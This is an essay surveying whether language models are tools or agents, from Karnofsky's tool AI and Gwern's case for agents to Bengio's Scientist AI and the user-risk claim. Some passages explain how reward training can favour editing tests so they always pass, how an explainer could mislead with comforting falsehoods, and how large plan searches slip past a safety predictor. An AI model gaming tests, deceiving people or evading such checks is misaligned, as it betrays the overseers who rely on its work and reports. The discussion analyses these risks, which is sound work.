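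Another answer to Floridi is that success can be evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, for instance, requires success in many environments but does not require understanding. Under this definition, only systems that fail often or succeed in very few environments, such as robot vacuum cleaners, could be agents without being intelligent. Floridi uses "intelligence" to mean something closer to understanding and reflection, so his claim about LLMs is only as strong as the argument that they lack these.

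Van Lier's own standard, that things can be up to an agent, leaves the status of LLMs open. She suggests that an agent's behaviour follows stable patterns from which it can always depart, so others can predict it only partly. Partial predictability isn't enough to make an LLM an agent, though. An LLM's output has it because each token is drawn with some randomness, but a loaded die is partly predictable too, and nothing is up to the die. Van Lier's questions about whether an LLM can choose not to respond, or settle anything without a prompt, are more useful. Chat assistants do refuse some requests, though their developers trained them to. An agent system can start work on a schedule, but someone usually has to set it.

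## The case for regarding language models as tools

LLMs are tools in the broad sense that people use them for their own ends. A tool in this sense could also be an agent, but many people who call LLMs tools mean that they are not agents. They hold that an LLM is a technology like a printing press or a calculator, and that it is a mistake to talk about its aims. Some of their arguments are about what LLMs can do and how they behave. Others are about whether there is a mind behind the output, and these could be sound without helping us predict what an LLM will do next.

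Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer policymakers a simple version of this case. They compare an LLM to a calculator, except that it returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of a correct number. They argue that neither understands what it is doing, so a named person must answer for the work. This is sensible advice for someone drafting a policy document, but it gives no reason to think that an LLM running in a loop with access to software will behave like a calculator. Others make more ambitious arguments about what sort of technology an LLM is.

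### A cultural and social technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups LLMs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Ideas pass from one mind to another through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how this transmission works, as printing and sound recording did.

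A social technology coordinates the knowledge and decisions of many people. The economist Friedrich Hayek described markets in this way. Suppose a flood closes a large copper mine. The price of copper rises, and a plumber on another continent switches to plastic pipes without hearing of the flood. The price leaves out nearly everything about the mine but gives the plumber the information that matters.

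According to Farrell and colleagues, LLMs share features with both prices and library catalogues. Training turns an enormous body of writing into a statistical summary that, like a price, loses a lot of detail. Like a library catalogue, an LLM helps people find what is already there, but it also lets them rework it, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the chatbot's responses.

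Farrell and colleagues think we see LLMs as agents because people have always used invented characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit, to pass on information. Real agents perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their models of it and set themselves new goals. A machine could in principle do this, but Farrell and colleagues expect that making LLMs larger will not produce such a machine. Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a "category error" to regard LLMs as self-motivated agents in the making.

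Three predictions follow from the view that LLMs are tools. LLMs should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, because training favours networks that do well on average. Widespread use might make people's writing and ideas more alike. Power should shift from those who supply the data to those who can make full use of the technology.

There is some evidence that LLMs express a narrower range of views than people do. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines 1,980 discussions among groups of five LLM agents on topics from human citizens' assemblies. The discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents began with only about a third as much diversity of opinion. Farrell and colleagues had suggested having models with different perspectives debate one another, but giving the agents different personas in these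 experiments did not make their discussions develop as human ones do. Flechtner concludes that LLMs can support people's reasoning on contested questions, but that the evidence does not justify treating them as autonomous participants. Their narrow range of views is a good reason to give their opinions less weight, but it is not evidence that they lack goals, since people with similar views are also agents.

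The view also implies that children should be better than LLMs at finding out what causes what. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Farrell, 2025) explains that LLMs learn from what people have written about the world, without direct contact with it, so they cannot try something, see what happens and learn from the result. This is a fair description of pretraining, but an agent system sees the results of its actions. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by trying moves.

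Even if LLMs are cultural and social technologies, they may be dangerous in ways that have little to do with anyone's intentions. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks before 2008, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Instabilities in that market grew into a global crisis that nobody intended. Regarding LLMs as cultural technologies therefore does not support the claim that they are harmful only in the wrong hands.

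### Human text and training by reward

Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, sums up this view by arguing that generative AI is mechanised tradition, because it works by formula and formulas are traditional. He adds that human culture is also pretty formulaic, and sees nothing wrong with that. But a chess player who knows only traditional openings and endgames can still use them to win, so we cannot infer from the origin of a system's methods whether it uses them to pursue a goal.

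Farrell and colleagues treat people's ratings of LLMs' responses as one more human contribution to the technology. That is reasonable for ratings, but when LLMs are trained on mathematics and programming, a computer program can reward a solution that no person has thought of.

Suppose developers train an LLM to repair software and reward it whenever the software passes a set of tests. Human writing describes several ways to get this reward, including fixing the fault, writing code that works only for the tested cases, and editing the tests so that they always pass. The reward determines which of these methods become more likely. If editing the tests works and nothing penalises it, training will favour it, although the developers never wanted it. If the LLM also learns to switch methods when one stops working, it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

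Training by reward does not always have this result. The LLM might learn only a habit of editing tests and keep doing it even when it no longer helped. Researchers can tell a habit from a goal only by changing what the actions lead to, as with the mouse on the ice. They cannot tell just from knowing that the system learned from human text.

A social technology can also be an agent. Kenton and colleagues' price-setting firm, for example, is both a social arrangement for coordinating people and an agent.

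### Libraries, librarians and new names

If LLMs only transmit and rearrange what people have written, it is not obvious how they can produce meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the cultural-technology view against this problem and then raise a harder one. They call their version of the view "bibliotechnism", which holds that LLMs are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

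The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because an author wrote it about him and the photocopier copied it. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. Copying individual words is not enough to give a whole sentence meaning. A program that draws words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the sentence would mean no more than the same marks blown into sand by the wind. Another program might take that sentence from a book and replace the name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it has meaning because the program preserves the form of the original.

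LLMs preserve a more general feature of their training text, which is that people can understand it. An LLM trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that an LLM's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing, even though the LLM means nothing by them.

New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre, but nobody had called him Marion Starlight, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text. According to a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something,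 but according to bibliotechnism, LLMs have no intentions.

Perhaps the intention belongs to a person. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated responses in post-training.** Models without this training can probably invent names too.
- **The developers.** They might have built the same LLM only to measure how probable sentences are.
- **The user.** A random generator could happen to produce the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
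- **The reader.** The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that the meaning of computer-generated text depends on what someone could come to know by reading it.

Lederman and Mahowald find the last of these the most promising, but think it allows too much to count as language. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could use the croaks to forecast the weather, but the frog would not be speaking English.

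They conclude that LLMs' use of new names is some evidence that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions, in the undemanding sense that Dennett defended. If a user says that Lu is a professor of French history, the LLM may go on to say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. This is easy to predict by assuming that the LLM believes what the user said, and very hard to predict from the weights. Fish also have beliefs in this sense, so an LLM could have them without being conscious or even intelligent.

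This evidence depends on the intuition that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with defenders of bibliotechnism who deny that it does. The danger is the same whoever is right about the name, because what matters for safety is whether ascribing beliefs and aims to a system helps predict what it will do.

Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever have since argued for a bolder conclusion. They argue that we are good at recognising acts such as answering a question, and that we speak literally when we say an LLM answered ours. This gives us an initial reason to think that it did. But answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so we have the same reason to think that LLMs have them.

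A sceptic can reply that we often use such verbs loosely. We say that a cash machine asks for a PIN without concluding that it wants to know the number. There is a better case for taking the verbs literally with LLMs, since they can explain and correct their answers. But their answers can also change with the wording of a question, which makes it less clear that they reflect stable beliefs.

Attempts to find such beliefs inside the networks have had limited success. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether an LLM represents a statement as true, and the probes did worse than chance on negations of their training statements. The probes had apparently picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples. LLMs may still have beliefs that these unreliable probes fail to detect.

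### Points of view and commitments

Tim Crane thinks that AI systems are just computers and do not have minds. He accepted Arnold's version of the argument, which is that only an organism with a point of view, perhaps a unified one, can have a mind. It is hard to see how ChatGPT or Claude could have a unified point of view, because hundreds of thousands of people may be prompting the same model at once and getting text written from all sorts of perspectives. If one person produced all this text, we would suspect that they were having some kind of breakdown.

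The number of simultaneous conversations is a good reason not to attribute a single point of view to the trained network. It is a weaker reason not to attribute one to a particular conversation or agent run, which has its own text and often its own notes. A chess program may be running on thousands of phones, playing white on some and black on others. Although the program as a whole has no side, each running copy plays consistently for one. Crane could answer that a running copy is not an organism either, but then the objection would rest mainly on the requirement that only organisms have minds, and the number of conversations would add little.

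Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that LLMs cannot be morally responsible for what they do because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of an LLM. It may write that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking them in another context, without treating either statement as binding. It may also give different answers to the same prompt, but only because the program draws tokens at random, which Keshet does not count as choosing.

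Keshet is right about random draws, but a program can avoid them by always picking the most probable token. If an LLM does anything like choosing, it does so in the computation that gives one continuation a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02. Keshet describes this computation as a product of learning to predict human text, and says that developers do not use sampling in training. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that the LLM has sampled. Keshet could reply that reward does not create commitments, so the conclusion about moral responsibility may still stand. But statistical regularities in human language do not fully explain the behavior of an LLM trained with reinforcement learning.

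Neither Crane's argument nor Keshet's would show that LLMs are safe. A system without a point of view can still transfer money to the wrong account or look for a way around a blocked command. If Keshet is right that an LLM cannot commit itself to anything, its statement that it will leave certain files alone is not a promise, and users need another reason to rely on it, such as thorough testing or a block on its access to the files.

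### Agents without a stable identity

Another reason to doubt that LLM-based systems are agents concerns their behaviour. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that we can treat something as an agent only if we can tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent later. Its actions and its description must also be reasonably consistent. A person's body and unified mind make this possible, as the law does for a company.

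LLM-based agents have trouble meeting these conditions because of how the underlying network works. It keeps no record of earlier runs. Its outputs vary randomly, and a small change in the wording of its input can change them greatly. It also receives all information about its environment as text, which can be ambiguous or deliberately misleading.

Perrier and Bennett think memory and other software reduce these problems but don't solve them. Stored notes are only more text for the network to read, and its next output may contradict them. Suppose an airline's agent promises a customer a refund and saves a note about it. If the software fails to retrieve that note the next day, the agent may refuse to pay. Two agents can also share a network and some of their notes, so the boundary between them may be unclear.

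Perrier and Bennett do not conclude that these systems are mere tools. They want developers to measure, before and after release, how well a system keeps its identity and goals. They also suspect that making a system more stable would reduce some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

One reply is that a goal can outlast whoever is pursuing it. Nurses on successive shifts can carry out one treatment plan by reading the patient's notes. Similarly, successive runs of a network can finish a large program if each run reads what the earlier ones recorded. Instability evidently does not prevent current agent systems from working towards a result over hundreds of steps.

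If Perrier and Bennett are right, LLM-based systems would be less able to pursue a harmful plan for months but more prone to accidents. Testing would also be less informative, because a system that behaved well in a test might behave differently when someone worded the task another way. Perrier and Bennett treat instability as a risk, especially where the stakes are high.

### AI as normal technology

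In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on what an LLM is than on how societies adopt new technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and may become superintelligent. Their thesis that AI is normal technology is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

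The prediction draws on research into how innovations spread. In a set of slides, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption, and the longer process of adapting to it. For example, LLMs are a method and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use such products to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually bring extreme personalisation. These stages take different amounts of time, so a sudden improvement in models need not cause an equally sudden change in the economy.

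One reason for delay is that a capable model may not be reliable enough to be useful. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each booking right, and its errors are independent, it will complete ten bookings without a mistake only about 35% of the time. A travel company would still have to check the agent's work, even though 90% may look impressive as a test score. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others, which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

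Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology surged after the release of GPT-5, apparently because the model disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found this strange, since a single product should not change anyone's view of the whole course of AI. By the same reasoning, the new proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not refute the thesis. Those results show what models can do, but the thesis is largely about how long new abilities take to come into widespread use. A better test is how quickly organisations let AI systems act without checking their work.

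Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis encourages complacency. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and argues that governments and researchers urgently need to prepare for superintelligent AI. People's reasons for liking a thesis are not evidence against it, but the two sides do disagree substantially about superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually conceived.

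If *AI as Normal Technology* is correct that adoption will be slow, its prediction bears on danger in a way that Crane's and Keshet's arguments do not, because people would have time to discover how AI systems fail and to limit what they can do. The paper discusses accidents and misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended, as well as misuse, so its thesis does not imply that all the danger comes from users. It recommends making societies resilient, so that they can withstand failures and recover from them. Any protection from slow adoption would also depend on people's decisions, because a company can give an agent system access to its bank account long before anyone knows how reliable the system is.

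## Whether AI systems can be kept as tools

Developers who worry about AI systems that act on their own could build systems that only give advice, a proposal safety researchers call tool AI. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for it in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that expected advanced AI to be an agent and wanted to give it safe goals. By his definitions, a tool displays the results of its calculations and an agent acts on them. He claimed that advanced AI would be far safer as a tool and that developers would build it that way by default. The first claim could be true even if developers do not build tools by default.

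### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the safety claim with an extreme example. Someone asks an AI system to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, whereas a tool would list both and let a person choose.

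Besides relying on people to catch bad plans, Karnofsky argued that a program without a goal of its own has no reason to trick anyone. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not deliberately mislead people about that option. People could also inspect its reasoning. Before giving a goal to an agent, they could ask the tool what would happen if the agent pursued it.

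His forecast rested on the software of the time, nearly all of which could run in this way. He also suspected, though not with high confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If programmers can separate those steps from acting in the code, they can leave out the instruction to act. LLMs do not fit this description well, because a trained network has no separate scoring step that a programmer could disconnect. But developers can still separate advice from action by deciding whether the surrounding software carries out the commands in a network's output.

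Karnofsky also responded to people who thought that an advanced AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He replied that people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Others thought that a program would need to collect data to score its options. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. He also said that people could gradually drop the approvals that proved unnecessary.

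The remaining objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the right response was to use security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents. That may be correct, but it weakens the forecast. If some people have strong reasons to build agents, advanced AI will stay in tool mode only if others prevent them.

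### Answers that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that tool AI has many of the same technical and safety problems as an agent, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. Google Maps is a reassuring example because a driver can easily see what following a route would involve. Recommendations for harder problems are more difficult to check. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. They would have to trust the tool, much as they would have to trust an agent.

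Developers could try to make the tool explain itself, but they would need a way to measure how good an explanation is. If they measure how satisfied people are, the tool can score well by telling them comforting falsehoods. If they measure how accurate people's expectations are, it can score well with a gloomy forecast that comes true because people believe it. Either way, the tool selects its words for their effect on the reader, just as the navigation program recommends whichever route drivers are most willing to follow.

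Some answers are easy to check even though they are hard to find. Mathematicians do not have to trust the system that wrote a proof in Lean, because a computer can verify every step. Karnofsky's safety claim is convincing in such cases. No comparable check exists for advice about a drug or an economic policy, and people may learn that the advice was bad only after they have followed it.

Yudkowsky also thought that Karnofsky had overestimated how much software works by making suggestions. People notice the programs that show them recommendations, but most code acts without waiting for approval. For example, computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture.

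### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed another way to have very capable AI without a single powerful agent. He imagined a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. His main example is a translation service, which might use deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but only to turn one text into another. Broad knowledge of the world would not by itself lead the service to make plans.

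Developing new services would itself be a service, which would involve asking clients what they want, suggesting and testing designs, and monitoring the finished products. AI could therefore speed up the development of AI without any system rewriting itself. A translation service, for example, would stay fixed while people used it, so its developers could test it thoroughly before release.

In this scheme, agents are one kind of product among others. Drexler expected people to build agents for particular tasks, but argued that open-ended agents that transform themselves would provide nothing the services could not. He concluded that there would be remarkably little incentive to build such open-ended agents. He also argued that people could guide and monitor research without approving every step. The report nevertheless lists serious risks. The services could help bad actors, make dangerous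 agents easier to build, and perhaps behave like an agent when combined.

Current AI fits only part of the proposal. Drexler expected general ability to come from many specialised systems, but developers now sell one general network for translation, legal research and programming. Coding agents are compatible with his proposal because they are agents for particular tasks. His claim about incentives is harder to defend for long projects. Building a complete piece of software involves deciding which service to use next, checking the result and changing the plan if the result is poor. Leaving these decisions to a person limits the project to that person's speed, but giving them to an LLM puts an agent in charge of the collection of services.

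### The cost of a human step

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will replace tools with agents because agents work faster and learn better. The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. If human review takes a share *h* of the time and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

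1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a decision takes ten seconds, five for the program and five for the person who approves its choice. A program ten times as fast reduces the total to 5.5 seconds, so the process runs about 1.8 times as fast. An infinitely fast program reduces it to five seconds, which only doubles the speed.

The owner therefore has more to gain from removing the person as the program improves. Removing the person would make the process twice as fast with the original program (five seconds instead of ten), but eleven times as fast with the program that is ten times as fast (0.5 seconds instead of 5.5). Gwern's example is automated share trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to its competitors. The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess tournaments where people could consult programs, good human judgement at first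 helped win games, but from about 2007 the programs were so strong that losses increasingly came from human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks.

Review can be worthwhile when the program makes mistakes. If 1% of its choices are wrong and each mistake takes an hour to fix, fixing mistakes takes an average of 36 seconds per decision. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each decision and catches half the mistakes saves an average of 18 seconds. If each mistake takes only a minute to fix, the average is 0.6 seconds per decision, and review wastes time. We should expect companies to drop human review first where errors are rare and easy to fix, and to drop it too early where the errors mostly harm somebody else.

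They could also review a sample. If a person checks one decision in ten, review takes an average of half a second per decision, and an infinitely fast program could make the original process 20 times as fast. The sample would help the company estimate how often the program goes wrong, but nine out of ten mistakes would get through.

Gwern admits that laws and the fear of disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain. In the comments on Karnofsky's objection, one reader compares agents with the atomic bomb and argues that people will build whatever they know to be possible. Another replies that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, a proposed nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactivity. The second reader adds, however, that such a weapon requires huge infrastructure and political will, while building an agent might require only knowledge once computers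 are powerful enough.

### Whether acting improves learning

Gwern also argues that tools will be less intelligent than agents, because a system that can choose its own data needs less data to learn the same amount. For example, finding a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range would take roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes only about ten tests, since each one rules out half of that range.

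Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data that somebody else collected. A record of random movements by a robot arm may not contain one successful grip, so a system that learns only from the record would have no example of success. A system that controls the arm can repeat its best attempt so far and improve on it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which brought it to professional level, and then became better than any human by playing against itself. Records of experts also leave out the situations that experts avoid. The Othello network trained on championship games failed for this reason once researchers began replacing its moves.

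However, Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a network attending to part of a sentence and a training program choosing which photographs to show next. These choices affect nothing outside the computer, and AlphaGo learned entirely on simulated boards. A developer could train a system through such actions and then sell a product that only displays answers. Drexler's separation of development from use is therefore a good reply, but it is incomplete because reinforcement learning can leave a tendency to pursue results in the finished product's weights.

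A finished product also needs to act when it can get missing information only by trying something. A coding agent can run a program, see the error and correct it. An adviser would have to ask a person to run the program and report back. It could learn the same thing, but much more slowly, so in such cases the argument about learning becomes the argument about speed.

### Whether an agent can always match a tool

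Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, which makes it a tool. It can therefore match a tool where actions don't help and do better where they do. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must operate long enough to make up for what it loses while learning this.

These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a program diagnoses faults in a company's computers, and each diagnosis is worth 10 points. An agent can also attempt a repair, which adds 5 points for 20% of faults and subtracts 5 points for the other 80%. An agent that attempts only the repairs that add points averages 11 points per fault, while one that always attempts a repair averages 7. If the agent correctly decides whether to attempt a repair with probability *q* for both kinds of fault, it averages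 6 + 5*q* points, so it has to be right more than 80% of the time to beat a tool that only diagnoses faults and averages 10.

The agent also loses points while it learns this judgement. If it attempts every repair for the first 100 faults, it falls 300 points behind the tool. Even with perfect judgement from then on, it gains only one point per fault, so it needs another 300 faults to catch up. If one of the early repairs wipes the company's only copy of its accounts, it may never catch up. The proof is correct about the best agent that could exist, but a company has to choose among the agents that developers have managed to train.

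The proof also compares only performance, not safety. An agent that has learned not to make payments may behave exactly like a tool that cannot make them, but the agent could still make one. Companies recognise this difference when they decide which employees get a key to the safe.

### How the forecast has fared

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Karnofsky's forecast looked fairly accurate, because ChatGPT was a very general system that displayed text and left everything else to the reader. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 discussion, one participant credits Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this but thinks Gwern was proving right in the end, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could.

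Another participant draws a more hopeful lesson. Safety researchers had used the example of a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because adding more water raises the probability that the cauldron is full. A robot controlled by an LLM would probably fill the cauldron and stop, since LLMs usually understand what people mean by such requests. Karnofsky's opponents seem to have been right that developers would build agents, but some of these opponents expected agents to take instructions far more literally than LLMs do. Other reasons to worry about agents do not depend on their taking instructions literally.

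Since then, developers have trained LLMs by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks and put them into agent systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the time horizons of leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

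This growth surprised even people who follow it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. The twelve-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

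A model with a time horizon of twelve hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so a twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can safely leave the model alone for twelve hours. Someone or something has to find out which tasks it failed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as what OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as what Google observed.

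The kind of task may explain part of the difference. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes its tests, but not for a good choice of research question. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

AI companies' own research departments are a good place to test the forecast because they have the best models and strong reasons to save time. According to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, OpenAI's researchers now use the equivalent of 3.1 days of agent work for each day a person works. People still set the research priorities, evaluate the results and decide whether to scale up a system or pause it.

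Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a similar division of labour. AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the process from start to finish, and people remained involved.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the situation had changed quickly or he was counting improvements to parts of the process.

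These reports fit Gwern's argument about speed better than Karnofsky's forecast. Companies have given agents much of the work and kept people for the decisions that agents still make badly, so people are now the slow part. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes human review as the next bottleneck in programming, which is where Amdahl's law predicts that companies will look for savings. Karnofsky's forecast still describes the many everyday uses of chat assistants that end with text on a screen.

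OpenAI also plans for its models to be more than tools. In October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI wants them to serve what people value, within fixed limits and under human oversight, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value.

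Suppose a manager tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, and the cheapest one lands after the manager's own talk. Google Maps would only list the flights, so it would not need values. An agent that makes the booking has to work out what the manager wanted or know when to ask. The Model Spec describes something like a good employee, and the safety of such a system depends on how well training instils that judgement. Karnofsky hoped that tools would make it unnecessary to solve this problem.

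### Capable systems without goals

Some researchers still want to build very capable AI that does not act. The most prominent is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. One of its two parts would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use them to calculate how probable an answer is.

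Suppose that, given the data, one theory of how a drug works has a probability of 0.7 and a rival theory has 0.3. The drug is safe with probability 0.9 if the first theory is true, and 0.2 if the rival is true. The system would calculate the probability that the drug is safe as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If it used only the more probable theory, it would report 0.9, which would hide a serious possibility that the drug is dangerous.

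Pretraining teaches an LLM to continue what people write, and people write with aims, including deception. Bengio and colleagues want their system to explain such text instead. If a minister says that unemployment has fallen, the statement is evidence about both unemployment and what the minister would like voters to believe.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors suggest using Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent carried out an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, so it cannot show how capable such a system would be compared with agents trained by reinforcement learning. If Gwern is right that acting greatly improves learning,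 the system could fall behind those agents.

Even a pure predictor might influence the world if its developers trained it carelessly. For example, a bank might have a 5% chance of failing if nobody expects trouble, but a published forecast of failure might cause a run on the bank that makes failure 99% likely. By the measure developers use to train LLMs, a forecast of 5% would have an average loss of about 0.20, while a forecast of 99% would have an average loss of about 0.06 because it would nearly always come true. A system that chose its forecasts for their accuracy after publication would therefore predict the failure and bring it about. Developers can avoid this by training the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

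It is harder to prevent someone from turning the predictor into part of an agent. Suppose a company uses it to estimate how likely each of three plans is to double sales, and it gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. A few lines of code could select the last plan, carry it out, add the results to the data and query the predictor again. The predictor has not changed and still has no goal, but the whole system now chooses actions to double sales. The system would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition because it would choose another plan if the predicted effects changed.

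Such an agent might still be safer than one with a goal hidden in its weights. Its goal would be written in a few lines that anyone could read, and its owner could use the predictor to check whether a plan would hurt anybody before carrying it out. This protection weakens as the search for plans grows. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one harmful plan in 10,000 as safe. A person who considers three plans will almost never encounter this error, but a program that searches through a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass. Those plans may also have the best predicted results, because they are not restricted by the limits that keep other plans safe.

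Bengio's guardrail could help only where somebody installs it, and a company in a hurry could use the same predictor to choose actions instead of blocking them. Karnofsky's answer to the race for power also applies here. To keep a predictor from becoming an agent, people would have to control who can run it and what other software they connect to it.

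## Whether the risks come from the users or from the systems

Controlling who can run an AI system makes most sense if the danger comes from its users, and many people think it does. Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, complains that he constantly hears the phrase "AI is just a tool" followed by the remark that what matters is how people use it. This is the user-risk claim: the dangers of LLMs depend on who uses them and how, and not on the systems themselves. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

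1. LLMs are tools.
2. Tools do nothing by themselves.
3. So the dangers of LLMs depend on their users and not on the systems.

The claim that the risks come from users is attractive because the user often clearly makes the difference. The same chat assistant can help a nurse write a kind letter to a patient and help a fraudster write a convincing one to a pensioner.

### Testing the argument

If a tool is anything that people use for their own ends, the first premise is true but the second is false, as dishwashers and sheepdogs show. If only things that a person actively guides are tools, the second premise is plausible, but the first is false of agent systems that work overnight without guidance. The argument therefore seems sound only if "tool" changes its meaning between the premises.

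*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a shift from guided tools to agents in the programs that companies use to test their own defences against hackers. The older programs are passive instruments. Someone can list all their possible actions, their settings limit what they affect, and only trained people can operate them. Nobody can list an LLM-based agent's possible actions in advance, its effects are open-ended, and people with little skill can use it. Happe and colleagues point out that some older programs lacked one of these three limits, but the others made up for it. LLM-based agents lack all three, so they have no remaining limit to compensate.

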